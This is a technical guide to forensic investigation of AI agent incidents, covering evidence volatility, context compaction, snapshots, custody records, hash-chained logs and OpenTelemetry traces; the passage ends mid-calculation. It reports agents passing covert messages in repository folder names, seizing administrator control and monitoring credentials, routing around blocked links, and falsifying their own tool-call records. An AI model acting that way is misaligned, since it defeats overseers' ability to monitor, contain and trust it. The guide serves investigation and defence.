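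This reply is convincing as far as the record goes, but the examiner still loses a way to check the log. With conventional software, the examiner can rerun the program and compare the results. If a payroll log shows a payment of £1,200 and the same program calculates £900 from the same input, the log is probably wrong. If an agent does something different on a rerun, the log may still be accurate. The examiner therefore depends more on other records, such as the bank's ledger.

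Courts faced a similar problem before language models existed. McKemmish describes a 2003 thesis by Spenceley, who argued that there was no rational basis for assuming that computers were highly reliable, and that courts should admit computer output only if a redundant mechanism would probably have detected an error. A bank's ledger can serve this purpose for an agent's payments, but many of an agent's other actions, such as editing a local file, have no such independent record.

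The reply also works better for some parts of the transcript than for others. The record of an erratic agent can be reliable if ordinary software writes it, as when the harness logs a tool call and its time. But if the agent writes in its memory file that the user approved a payment, that note is model output. An examiner can establish that the agent wrote the note, but needs other evidence that the user approved the payment.

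The argument is strongest against findings about causes. A transcript can show that an agent paid a certain account after reading a bill. But the claim that it paid because of a sentence in the bill depends on what it would have done without that sentence, which no log contains. Gruber and Hilgert warn that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation of the agent's behaviour.

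Reruns can help here, as long as the examiner reports a rate. Suppose the agent makes the payment in 12 of 20 reruns with the sentence and in none of 20 without it. If the sentence had no effect, all 12 payments would fall in the first group by chance only about once in 44,000 times. A second examiner who repeats the test could get 9 payments without contradicting the first, because 12 out of 20 is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If the second examiner gets none, the two probably did not test the same conditions, and they should compare their models, settings and inputs before either testifies about the cause.

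## What to capture first: the order of volatility for agent state

Two examiners can compare an agent's model, settings and inputs only if somebody saved them in time, and some of this material lasts only a few minutes. The usual rule is to collect evidence in order of volatility, starting with whatever will disappear soonest and ending with the records that last longest.

### The original list

Farmer and Venema (1999) taught the order of volatility in a class on Unix forensics. Farmer and Venema (2000) explained the reasoning behind it in *Forensic Computer Analysis*. The machine's normal activity destroys evidence, and each step the examiner takes destroys a little more, so the examiner has only one chance to collect it.

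Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, turned the rule into official advice from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Their document, also known as RFC 3227, gives this example for a typical computer:

1. Processor registers and cache
2. Memory, the list of running processes, and the kernel's network tables and statistics
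3. Temporary file systems
4. Disk
5. Remote logs and monitoring data
6. Physical configuration and network layout
7. Archival media

RFC 3227, "Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving," advises examiners to finish collecting evidence before they shut the machine down or begin analysis. It also advises them to run their tools from protected media, because an intruder may have altered the programs on the machine.

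RFC 3227, published in 2002, is still the IETF's advice on this subject because it is the only document in *BCP 55*, the IETF's entry for current best practice. The RFC's age matters less because Brezinski and Killalea offered their order of volatility only as an example and told examiners to determine the right order for each system.

### The list for an agent

The 2002 list ranks storage media. With an agent, the software's deletion rules matter just as much, because one file can last an hour and another on the same disk a month. The figures below for OpenClaw's subagent records and logs come from Gruber and Hilgert, who studied a version from February 2026. The other OpenClaw figures come from the project's later documentation, and the Claude Code figures come from Anthropic.

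| Layer | What ends it | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Request in progress, model-server caches | The response finishes or the server reuses the memory | Seconds to minutes |
| Live context window | Compaction, or the end of the session | Until the next compaction |
| Sandbox memory and processes | The process stops or the sandbox closes | The length of the task |
| Sandbox file system | Somebody or something deletes the sandbox | Often the length of the task |
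| Subagent records | A cleanup deadline | OpenClaw: 60 minutes by default, sometimes less |
| Temporary logs | Cleanup when the program starts | OpenClaw: 24 hours |
| Session transcripts | An age limit | Claude Code: 30 days by default; OpenClaw: 24 hours for some scheduled jobs |
| Long-term memory files | An edit by the agent or a person | No limit, but the content can change at any step |
| Provider-side copies | The provider's retention schedule | Depends on the provider and the contract |

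With a hosted model, only the provider can capture the first layer. Everyone else should start with the second.

Many of these lifetimes depend on events as well as on time. OpenClaw clears old logs at startup and when its logging settings change, so a log from three days ago may still exist on a machine that has run without interruption. Claude Code applies its 30-day limit each time it starts, according to dev.ua's *Claude Code users complain that their chat history is mysteriously disappearing*. It also keeps a small file for each running session, which it removes when the session exits or, after a crash, at the next launch.

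Unattended sessions tend to be kept for the shortest time. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the program archives ordinary conversations when they reach the 30-day limit but deletes entries from automated work such as subagents. Scheduled jobs that run in their own session leave the session store after 24 hours. If such a job went wrong on Friday night, its session may be gone from the store by Monday morning, though an archived copy may remain. Each agent also has a disk budget, 10 GB by default. When stored sessions exceed it, OpenClaw can remove the oldest archives, so a busy agent may lose the records of an earlier incident.

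The same documentation describes transcripts stored in a database, but Gruber and Hilgert found them in separate text files a few months earlier. The examiner therefore needs the version number before relying on any published figure for how long an artifact lasts.

Memory files belong near the bottom of the list because Claude Code's cleanup doesn't delete them. But the agent can rewrite one at any step, so even a year-old file may contain text written a minute ago. Examiners should copy these files early if the agent is still running.

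Remote records may also deserve a higher place than the 2002 list gives them. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue reports from experience, without giving figures, that firewall logs of connections to AI services are likely to be the first evidence lost. Fortuna, in *When the AI lies to its own logs*, writes that relevant data expires within seven to thirty days in many deployments, but cites no source. Neither claim is precise enough to plan around, but it takes little extra effort to have a colleague request the remote logs while somebody else captures the machine. Brezinski and Killalea already recommend collecting from several devices in parallel.

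Farmer and Venema point out that a deleted file's content often remains in the disk blocks that held it, so an examiner may be able to recover parts of an expired transcript from a laptop. If a cloud service has destroyed the whole sandbox, however, the examiner usually has no disk to search.

### How compaction destroys evidence

Compaction removes evidence during normal operation. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* explains that Docker's agent summarises its own history once the estimated length passes 90% of the context window. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* gives the same default threshold for one of the methods in Inspect, the institute's testing framework.

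An examiner may have very little time to capture the context before compaction. Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens and compaction starts at 180,000. The context now holds 160,000 tokens, and each step adds about 4,000, so the agent will reach the threshold in about five steps. At 20 seconds a step, the examiner has about 100 seconds.

Suppose also that the agent has read a setup guide containing an instruction to delete a branch of the code. The summary may mention only that the agent followed the setup guide. The model then works from the summary, and whether the original instruction survives depends on the harness. OpenClaw's transcript marks each compaction, so the examiner can at least see where the context changed. But Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a form of compaction that replaces the full conversation history in the developer's own program. If that program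 saves just the current history, the summary overwrites the only local copy of the instruction.

According to the same documentation, Anthropic's server can remove old tool results from a request before the model receives it. This causes the opposite problem, because the harness may still have those results in its transcript and an examiner could wrongly assume that the model had them in context when it acted.

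Compaction can also add new material to the context. Anthropic explains that Claude Code re-reads up to five files immediately after compaction. If somebody has edited one of them since the model first read it, the model now has a different text from the one it acted on. Inspect has an option, off by default, that warns the model to save content to memory before compaction. With that option on, the memory files may change at the same time as the context.

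Examiners need to capture a subagent's context separately from its parent's. In Claude Code, a subagent returns only a summary and a little metadata to the parent's context window, so an examiner who saves only the parent's context will get the subagent's conclusion without the pages that led to it.

### What a snapshot contains

A snapshot records the state of a sandbox at one moment. How much it includes depends on the kind of sandbox.

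A container is a group of ordinary processes that share the host machine's kernel. Its files are a read-only image with a writable layer on top. Saving a container as a new image keeps the writable layer, including any script the agent wrote there, but leaves out the memory and any storage attached from outside. A separate technique, checkpointing, also saves the processes' memory.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and the software that runs it can save its disk, memory and processor state together. It does this without starting any program inside the machine, which fits the advice against trusting programs on a suspect system. The saved memory may include the context that OpenClaw assembles for each call, which a disk image lacks.

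The examiner must first find out where the harness runs. If it runs on a different machine from the sandbox, a snapshot of the sandbox will show what the agent's commands did but will not contain any of the agent's context.

Copying only the contents of files can also miss evidence. OpenAI found that from 8 July 2026 its agents were passing messages to each other in the names of folders on Artifactory, the internal server that supplied them with software packages. Exporting the files inside those folders would have missed the messages. The bit-level copy that Brezinski and Killalea recommend would have kept them.

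Snapshots also need careful storage. Anthropic warns that a dump of Claude Code's memory contains the full conversation and any credentials the program held. If someone restores a memory snapshot with working network connections, the agent may resume its task, so the first restoration should be offline.

### Let it run, pause, snapshot or kill

Letting the agent run keeps its memory and processes alive and produces more records, which may show how far the problem extends. But it also allows further harm and steadily loses older context. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity. Responders traced it to a hacking test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. A week later, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable.

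A running agent can also remove evidence. On 19 July, an alert came at 12:03 UTC and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. OpenAI's timeline lists the deletion of agent-created computing units and storage volumes at 17:11, but that entry does not identify who deleted them.

Pausing the machine freezes its processes with their memory intact, so the agent takes no further steps. The connection to the model can time out during the pause, which may lose the response in progress. Deletion schedules elsewhere, such as the provider's, keep running. When the machine resumes, its clock may jump forward, and the harness may delete everything that passed its age limit during the pause.

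Cutting the network is a poor substitute for freezing the agent. Brezinski and Killalea warn that a machine may contain a "deadman switch", a program that wipes evidence when the machine is disconnected. Even without such a program, an agent that loses access through its tools but can still reach its model receives an error message and may look for another route. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent that could not open the web links in a spreadsheet task tried to reach them through Artifactory. Responders should freeze the agent, or cut its connection to the model, before they block its tools.

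A snapshot preserves the most, but it takes time and does not stop the agent, which may change files before the snapshot has copied them. Pausing the agent before taking the snapshot stops its activity and prevents these changes.

Killing the agent is the fastest way to stop further steps, although programs it has already started may continue. Killing it also destroys the contents of memory, any context the harness had not saved and, in a disposable sandbox, the files. Transcripts stored elsewhere survive. A forced stop may leave slightly more evidence than a normal exit because the harness cannot clean up first. If an agent is emptying a bank account and nobody can pause it within seconds, the responder should kill it and accept the loss of evidence.

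### Why questioning the live agent changes the evidence

Asking the agent what it has just done can disturb the state investigators need to capture, even if it usually produces a fluent answer. Farmer and Venema's class called this problem the "Heisenberg principle of computer forensics", after the physicist associated with the idea that measuring a system disturbs it.

The question adds to the transcript and takes up space in the context, so it can trigger the compaction that removes the evidence. In the example above, pasting in a 20,000-token log and asking for an explanation would trigger compaction. The agent may also open files to prepare its answer, which can update their access times, or run commands that overwrite other traces.

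The wording of a question can also influence the answer. "Why did you delete the branch?" implies that the model deleted it, and the model may give a plausible reason even if a scheduled job was responsible. The model generates its answer from whatever is in its context now, rather than retrieving a stored memory of the decision.

Investigators who still want to question the agent can do so later, using a restored copy that can access only the model. They can ask several copies the same question in different words and see whether the answers agree. Consistent answers may suggest where to look next, but they are weaker evidence than the transcript.

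### Containment against preservation at OpenAI

OpenAI's responses in July 2026 show both what preservation can achieve and how quickly containment can put evidence at risk.

OpenAI took Artifactory, an internal service, offline on 5 July and preserved its storage. A rebuilt server was running less than five and a half hours after OpenAI opened the incident. Those leading the response did not yet understand how important the agents' message board was, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. This is a good argument for collecting evidence before analysing it, because the responders could not have known which files would matter. OpenAI's later timeline lists agents' activity on the old server as far back as 20 April. The preserved storage may have helped to establish those dates, though OpenAI does not give a source for each entry.

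The response on 19 and 20 July was larger and more mixed. Agents had been storing files and credentials in an account at an outside storage service. OpenAI preserved the files before removing them from public view, and responders found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, and the same storage account also appeared in its records. If OpenAI had simply deleted the files, connecting the two incidents might have taken much longer.

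Responders also shut down six computing units that the models had created and removed 22 administrator accounts. They disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They reimaged the worker machines they knew were compromised, replacing everything on the disk with a clean installation. They also began rebuilding the cluster, a database and the storage systems.

In its account of this initial response, OpenAI does not say whether anyone copied the disks or memory of those machines before reimaging them. The responders may have done so, since a public report need not list every forensic step, but a reader cannot tell whether an outside examiner could still check what was running on the machines.

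The agents' own records survived the reimaging, since OpenAI later analysed the recorded test runs. OpenAI also moved the saved versions of the affected models into restricted storage, and anyone who wants to rerun part of the incident will need them. However, a transcript cannot replace the state of the machine. If an agent started a program in the background, the transcript would show the command and its immediate output, but possibly nothing about what the program did an hour later.

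The responders had good reason to act quickly, because agents had gained administrator-level control of the cluster and the credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. An intruder with those credentials may be able to interfere with the monitoring records, which made copies taken from outside the machines more valuable.

### The first hour with one coding agent

Suppose a coding agent and its harness run on the same virtual machine in a company's cloud account. At 14:00 a developer notices the agent deleting branches in a repository unrelated to its task. Two responders are available, one to handle the machine and the other to handle outside records.

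1. **14:00 to 14:03.** The first responder writes down the time, the difference between the machine's clock and UTC, and what is on the screen. Nobody types a message to the agent, closes the session or restarts anything.
2. **14:03 to 14:05.** The first responder pauses the virtual machine from the cloud console. The second then revokes the agent's access to the repository. If pausing fails, they revoke access immediately and stop the agent.
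3. **14:05 to 14:25.** The first responder takes a snapshot of the memory and disk, including any attached storage and any separate machines on which subagents are running. They compute a digest of each file and move the copies to storage that the agent's credentials cannot reach.
4. **14:05 to 14:30.** Meanwhile, the second responder exports the firewall logs and the repository's activity log, asks the repository host to keep the deleted branches, and asks the model provider to preserve its records.
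5. **14:25 to 14:45.** The first responder opens a second copy of the disk as read-only, without starting the agent. They check that it contains the transcripts of the main agent and its subagents, the memory files, the settings and the temporary files. They also confirm that the memory image is readable. At this stage they are checking only that the evidence is there.
6. **14:45 to 15:00.** The responders replace every credential that the machine held and set up a clean machine for the developer, leaving the original paused. They record what they failed to capture, such as the response that was in progress at 14:03.

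This sequence depends on a platform that can save memory, which someone has to set up before an incident. On a developer's laptop, the first responder would have to capture memory with a tool from a protected drive, then copy the temporary folders before shutting down. Claude Code keeps its scratch files in the system's temporary directory, which may be cleared on restart.

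## Chain of custody and evidence integrity

By the end of the first hour, the two responders have a memory image, a copy of the disk and logs from several outside services. A court may not see this evidence for a year, and someone will then have to account for what happened to each item in the meantime. Chain of custody is the documented history of who held an item of evidence, when, and what they did to it. It is separate from integrity, which means only that nobody has altered the item since a stated moment.

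An item can change even when its chain of custody is complete. Suppose an analyst signs for a transcript, opens it in a spreadsheet program, saves it and hands it to a colleague, and the custody log lists every step. If the program keeps only 15 digits of a long number, as many do, the 18-digit message identifiers in the saved file will end in zeros and no longer match those in the other logs.

Integrity can also hold without a chain of custody. If someone finds a copy of the transcript on an unlabelled USB stick, and its digest matches the one the responders computed on the day of the incident, the content has not changed since then. But nobody can say who has had the stick or read the client data on it.

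A matching digest can make up for a gap in the custody log, but only for the time after someone first computed the digest. For anything earlier, the examiner depends on the log.

### The custody record for a cloud export

A seized laptop exists before the examiner arrives. An exported transcript does not, because the cloud service creates the file in response to a query. Two employees who export "the session" with different filters will get different files, each with a valid digest. The custody record therefore has to explain how the file came into being. If the assistant that emailed a client list on 10 March had run in the cloud, the record might look like this:

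| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Exporter | A named IT administrator, using a read-only audit account |
| Source | The supplier's production log store, with the software version |
| Time of export | 11 March, 09:14 to 09:22 UTC |
| Query | All events in session 4471 from 00:00 to 24:00 UTC on 10 March |
| Format | JSON text converted from a database, with times cut to whole seconds |
| Size and digest | 2,316 records; SHA-256 digest computed at 09:23 |
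| Omissions | Subagent sessions, model reasoning, attachments over 10 MB |
| Later handling | Each transfer, with the person, time, purpose and a fresh digest |

The omissions are the hardest part to fill in, because the exporter has to know what the query failed to match. For instance, filtering on one session leaves out the subagents' sessions. Many services also return results in pages, and a script that stops after the first page produces a file that looks complete but ends in the middle of the incident. Rerunning the query is an easy check. The two files may have different digests only because the service changed the order of the records, so the examiner should compare them record by record.

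Somebody may also have removed confidential text on purpose. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a "redaction receipt" that identifies the removed field and the policy behind its removal, and keeps a digest of the original text. If a court later orders disclosure, the examiner can use the digest to check that the text produced is the text removed. However, a digest does not hide a short value such as a phone number well, because anyone can compute the digests of all possible numbers and look for a match.

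The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what such a record has to cover. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried it out with a colleague from Redwood Research. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the period under investigation and supplied about 1,300 transcripts and a dump of about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. The investigators had fewer transcripts on their first two visits, and even the final data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. Because of these limits, the investigators' failure to find something is weaker evidence that it did not happen.

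### Three records in a chain

Examiners compute digests with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 256 bits. Nobody has found two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. But a digest stored beside the transcript offers little protection, because whoever edits the transcript can compute a new digest to replace the old one.

A hash chain makes this harder by including the previous record's digest in the calculation of the next. A toy version is simple enough to work by hand. Take the previous digest (0 for the first record), add the amount of the payment, multiply by 37 and keep the last three digits. An agent makes payments of £120, £900 and £45:

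| Record | Original payment | Original digest | Rewritten payment | Rewritten digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £120 | 440 | £120 | 440 |
| 2 | £900 | 580 | £90 | 610 |
| 3 | £45 | 125 | £45 | 235 |

Suppose somebody changes £900 to £90 and changes nothing else. An examiner who recalculates the second digest gets (440 + 90) × 37 = 19,610, whose last three digits are 610. The log has 580, which reveals the edit. If the editor also replaces 580 with 610, the mismatch moves to record 3, where the calculation now gives 235 and the log has 125.

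An editor who controls the whole log can replace that digest too. This produces the rewritten chain in the table, in which every digest is correct. An examiner who has only this log cannot detect the change, however strong the hash function is.

Suppose that at 10:00, just after the third payment, the log's operator sends the digest 125 to an outside timestamping service, which signs it together with the time. If somebody rewrites the chain at 11:00, its third digest becomes 235 and no longer matches the signed one. The examiner can tell that the log has changed since 10:00, but not which record changed, because the service never received the payments. For the same reason, the operator can submit a digest without revealing anybody's data.

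The outside digest, often called an anchor, protects only the records written before it. If the log is anchored once an hour, up to an hour of records can be unprotected. Someone who rewrote those records at 9:55, for example, would have the false version anchored at 10:00.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log in much the same way and acknowledges that only an outside anchor exposes a complete rewrite of the log. The anchor must also be outside the operator's control. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log in the operator's own domain still requires people to trust the operator.

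### Keys, trees and write-once storage

Logging software can also use a secret key, so that an editor who lacks the key cannot compute valid digests. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test of such a log with five kinds of tampering, including deletion and reordering. The researchers tried each kind 100 times on ten-entry logs, and the check detected all 500 changes. The editor never knew the key in these trials, so the result does not apply if the agent can read the key from the machine it runs on.

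With a keyed hash, anyone who can check the log can also forge it, because both tasks need the same key. A digital signature avoids this by using a private key to sign and a public one to check. Schneier and Kelsey proposed in 1999 that logging software should keep replacing its key and destroying the old one, so that an intruder who steals the current key cannot forge earlier entries. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for sealing the records of agent runs, builds on this work.

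NovaFabric also uses a Merkle tree. The software hashes every record, then repeatedly hashes the digests together in pairs until a single digest remains, which the operator can anchor. This lets someone prove that one record belongs to the log without disclosing the others. For a log of 17,000 events, such as the one Hugging Face analysed, the proof takes about 15 digests. A company could show a court one disputed tool call and keep its other customers' data private.

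Write-once storage prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. This preserves the original content, whereas a hash only lets investigators detect that the content has changed. Some services let an administrator remove this protection, so the custody record should list who could do so.

### What a valid hash leaves open

A hash cannot prove that a record was true or complete when the software wrote it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with aider, a coding agent, by adding a hash chain to its records and then making the harness write false ones. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

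Records can also be incomplete unintentionally. Dai and colleagues ran another coding agent, SWE-agent, without modifying it. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records had gaps of this or a similar kind. An examiner would see no sign in the transcript that a step was missing, and could not tell what the model had first tried to do.

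Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. Dai and colleagues made one small change in each of 115 records and gave every altered copy to three human readers. By majority vote, the readers recognised 37% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered ones.

### When the agent can write to its own records

Investigators of an AI agent incident have to consider that the agent may have altered the evidence, as a human suspect might. An agent with a shell can edit any file its account can write to, which may include its own transcript. A conventional program doesn't usually edit its own log unless somebody wrote it to do so.

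When METR evaluated transcripts from a real incident, it found that agents had falsified tool-call records in parts of roughly 7% of them, though every case it saw was small in scale.

Examiners should therefore give more weight to records that the agent could not have changed. In the client list case, a note in the agent's memory file that it "sent the summary to the client" is weak evidence. The transcript is better because the harness writes it, though the agent may be able to edit it. OpenClaw's runtime log is a useful comparison, but it comes from the same program on the same machine. The mail provider's delivery log is much stronger evidence of whether the email went out and who received it. It doesn't show why the agent chose that address, so the examiner still needs the transcript.

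Whether an agent could reach a record depends on the credentials it held at the time. Even a monitoring system on another machine may be within reach. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained the credentials for the company's monitoring sensors. The examiner should check which credentials the agent held before relying on records from such a system.

Dai and colleagues tested how much an outside record can add by logging the traffic between the harness and the model, and the programs the harness started, in a ledger that the harness could not write to. They compared this ledger with the harness's own record. Entries missing from the harness's record pointed to omissions, while entries that appeared only there pointed to fabrication or rewriting.

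In the strictest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before making 84 new runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations. On the 84 unaltered records, the check for fabrications and rewrites raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 from which SWE-agent had dropped replies. The researchers also checked the ledger against the model provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and the two matched exactly.

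These are strong results, but the tasks lasted at most seven minutes. The traffic log also does not expose a false record when the harness has given the model the same false information. In a separate experiment, the researchers had a harness report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in its record. The traffic log contained the same false result, but the log of programs had each test's exit code, which revealed the false report in all 11 runs where it occurred.

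### When two logs disagree

A disagreement between two logs is evidence even before anyone knows which log is correct. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email with an attachment. The agent's log is signed and its hash chain verifies, but it lists three such emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four.

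Without the gateway, nobody would have known to ask who sent the fourth email. The agent may have sent it by a route that its harness did not log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao does not attribute the email to anyone until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending program, shows who sent it.

If an email instead appears in the agent's log but not the gateway's, the call may have failed, the agent's entry may be false, or the gateway may have already deleted its own entry. Before drawing any conclusion, the examiner should rule out ordinary causes such as different clocks or retention periods. In another of Zhao's examples, the approval server's log for the relevant hour is missing after a storage migration, so the lack of an approval in the surviving records does not show that nobody approved the email.

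Zhao also shows that refuting a claim takes less evidence than confirming it. One email without an approval refutes the firm's claim if the approval log is complete. To confirm the claim, the firm needs an independent record that would have captured every email the agent sent, and an approval for each.

### Rules 901 and 902

In US federal courts, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever offers an item to produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what they claim it is. This is a low threshold, and the other side can still dispute the item's weight before the jury. One accepted way to authenticate machine records is to describe the process or system that produced them and show that it produces an accurate result.

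Since December 2017, Federal Rules of Evidence 902(13) and 902(14) have allowed a qualified person to authenticate electronic evidence by written certification instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system, such as an agent harness's log of tool calls. Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, which is usually authenticated by showing that the original and the copy have the same hash digest. The party offering the evidence must give the other side written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

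A transcript copied from a laptop may need both certificates, one for how the harness produced it and one for the copying. A cloud export fits Rule 902(14) less easily because there may be no original file to compare it with. Its certificate would have to describe the query and the conversion, which is another reason to record both during the export.

A certificate establishes only authenticity, so the other side can still object that a statement in the transcript is hearsay, irrelevant or false. With an agent, the certifier can vouch for an "accurate result" only in the sense that the harness recorded the model's words correctly, not that the words are true. If the harness were SWE-agent, which drops some replies, the other side could challenge the recording too.

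### Proposals and their adoption

Several groups have proposed tamper-evident logs for agents, but few have reached ordinary use. Emirdag's draft would have the agent's operator sign and chain a record of every important action, such as a payment or a contract, and register it with an independent custodian. The custodian could not delete or reorder records, and would reject any that broke the chain. The records would be numbered in sequence, so a gap would reveal any that went missing after numbering. But the operator's own software captures the actions, and an action it never captured would leave no gap.

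The general architecture behind this draft is further along. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) appeared in the IETF's document series in June. Emirdag's draft, which applies the architecture to agents, was still an individual submission in July, without the backing of a working group, and expires on 15 October 2026 unless renewed.

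An IETF working group has adopted a different draft, on identity management for agents, that requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested but not its arguments, such as the recipient of an email. A log could meet that minimum without identifying who received the client list.

AgentTrace is an open-source program that checks hash chains, keeps a custody ledger, and treats whether anyone edited a log as a separate question from whether anything is missing. It is at version 0.1.0, and its developers have tested it only on synthetic data. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain.

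Dai and colleagues audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three had an append-only log that the framework wrote about itself, one of them with a checksum, and the other thirteen had no such log. A language model made these judgements, quoting the code for each, and a second model from another company also found no framework that met the standard.

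## Observability platforms and OpenTelemetry traces as evidence

Many companies that run agents send a second record of each run to an observability platform, a service that collects data from running software so that engineers can see why it is slow, failing or expensive. LangSmith, Langfuse and Datadog offer this service for agents. The record can remain after the agent's sandbox is deleted, which makes it attractive to an examiner. But engineers mostly look for patterns across many runs and can do without the record of any single run, whereas an investigation may depend on one.

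### How software records a trace

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes a specification and code libraries for recording what software does. A span records one timed operation, such as a call to a model. A trace is the tree of spans belonging to one request.

OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* specifies how the library creates a span. If the operation is part of a larger one, the new span takes the larger operation's trace identifier. Otherwise the library generates a new trace identifier. A component called the sampler then determines whether to keep the span, and the library gives the span its own identifier. Each span also stores its parent's identifier, so the platform can arrange a flat list of spans as a tree.

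A finished span usually waits in a queue inside the agent's process until an exporter sends it over the network in a batch. Many companies use a separate program, called a collector, that receives spans from several sources, can filter or change them, and forwards them to the platform. Spans can go missing at each of these points.

When one agent hands a request to another, the request stays in one trace only if the first agent also passes on the trace identifier. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write a separate log, so anyone following a request has to join the logs.

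### One run as a tree of spans

Suppose the assistant that emailed the client list had produced OpenTelemetry traces. The run might look like this, with the start time and duration of each span:

```
invoke_agent mail-assistant     09:00:00.0   12.6 s
├─ chat model-a                 09:00:00.1    3.0 s
├─ execute_tool read_file       09:00:03.2    0.1 s
├─ chat model-a                 09:00:03.4    4.1 s
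├─ execute_tool send_email      09:00:07.6    0.9 s
└─ chat model-a                 09:00:08.6    3.9 s
```

Each span has attributes, which are named values. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines them for model and tool calls, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* for the agent as a whole. These are some of the most useful to an examiner:

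| Span | Normally recorded, if available | Recorded only if somebody opts in |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version`, `gen_ai.conversation.id` | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` |
| `chat` | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |
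| `execute_tool` | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` |

The middle column shows which model the agent used, and that the agent read a file and called the email tool within 13 seconds. It doesn't include the name of the file, the recipient or the user's request. The token counts give a hint of the file's length. If the second model call had 9,000 more input tokens than the first, the file was probably long.

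The tree also links model calls to tool calls less firmly than it appears to, because both tool calls here are children of the run, not of the model call that requested them. The call identifier would connect them, but on the model's side it appears only in the output messages, which are opt-in. Without those messages, the examiner has to match calls by their order, which works in this example because everything happened in sequence. If several model calls had run in parallel, the order might fit more than one pairing.

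Real span trees are larger. In *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), researchers recorded agents with Langfuse and typically got tens to a few hundred spans per run. But more spans don't necessarily explain a decision. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists retrieved passages, memory items and the reasons for tool calls among the things the span model does not fully capture.

### The status of the conventions

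OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions are unfinished. Its pages list their status as "Development", and the page titled *Moved* redirects readers to a separate repository. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the move took place in June 2026, and the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. An examiner therefore can't assume that "OpenTelemetry-compliant" refers to one fixed list of fields.

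Older versions of the conventions also remain in use. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* tells developers of existing recording tools that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier to keep that version as the default until a user opts in to the newer one. Two agents in the same company may therefore record the same fact under different names, and a search for the newer name will miss spans that use the older one.

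### Content missing or cut short

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they are often large and sensitive. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that in the Python library for OpenAI's models, for example, a developer has to switch on the capture of prompts and replies. A default trace shows that the assistant sent an email at 09:00:07 but not who received it.

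Operators who want to keep the content can record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and record a reference to it on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. This allows stricter access controls, but the examiner needs both the traces and the stored content, which may be deleted on different schedules. The conventions don't yet define a common format for the reference.

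Even captured content may be incomplete. Recording tools may shorten individual messages while keeping the data structure valid, and platforms have their own size limits. A 40-page document cut to its first page will open without an error, even if the instruction that misled the agent was on page 30. The OpenTelemetry specification requires a count of the attributes that the library dropped because of its limits, but this count doesn't include attributes whose values were only shortened.

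Token counts offer a rough check on whether the saved messages are complete. If the model received 52,000 input tokens and the saved messages come to about 6,000, most of the text is missing. Small differences are weak evidence of missing text, because tool definitions and the provider's own formatting can add to the total.

### What sampling does to an incident

OpenTelemetry's default sampler keeps every trace, but operators can keep only a fraction to reduce cost. With the usual settings, the library applies the sampling rule when a trace begins and uses the result for every later span. The names of the agent and the model may be available at that point, but the agent's later actions are not. An incident's trace is therefore no more likely to be kept than a routine one.

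At 10% sampling, the trace of a single incident survives one time in ten. Suppose five agents contributed to an incident and each started its own trace. If the decisions are independent, the probability that all five traces survive is

0.1^5 = 0.00001

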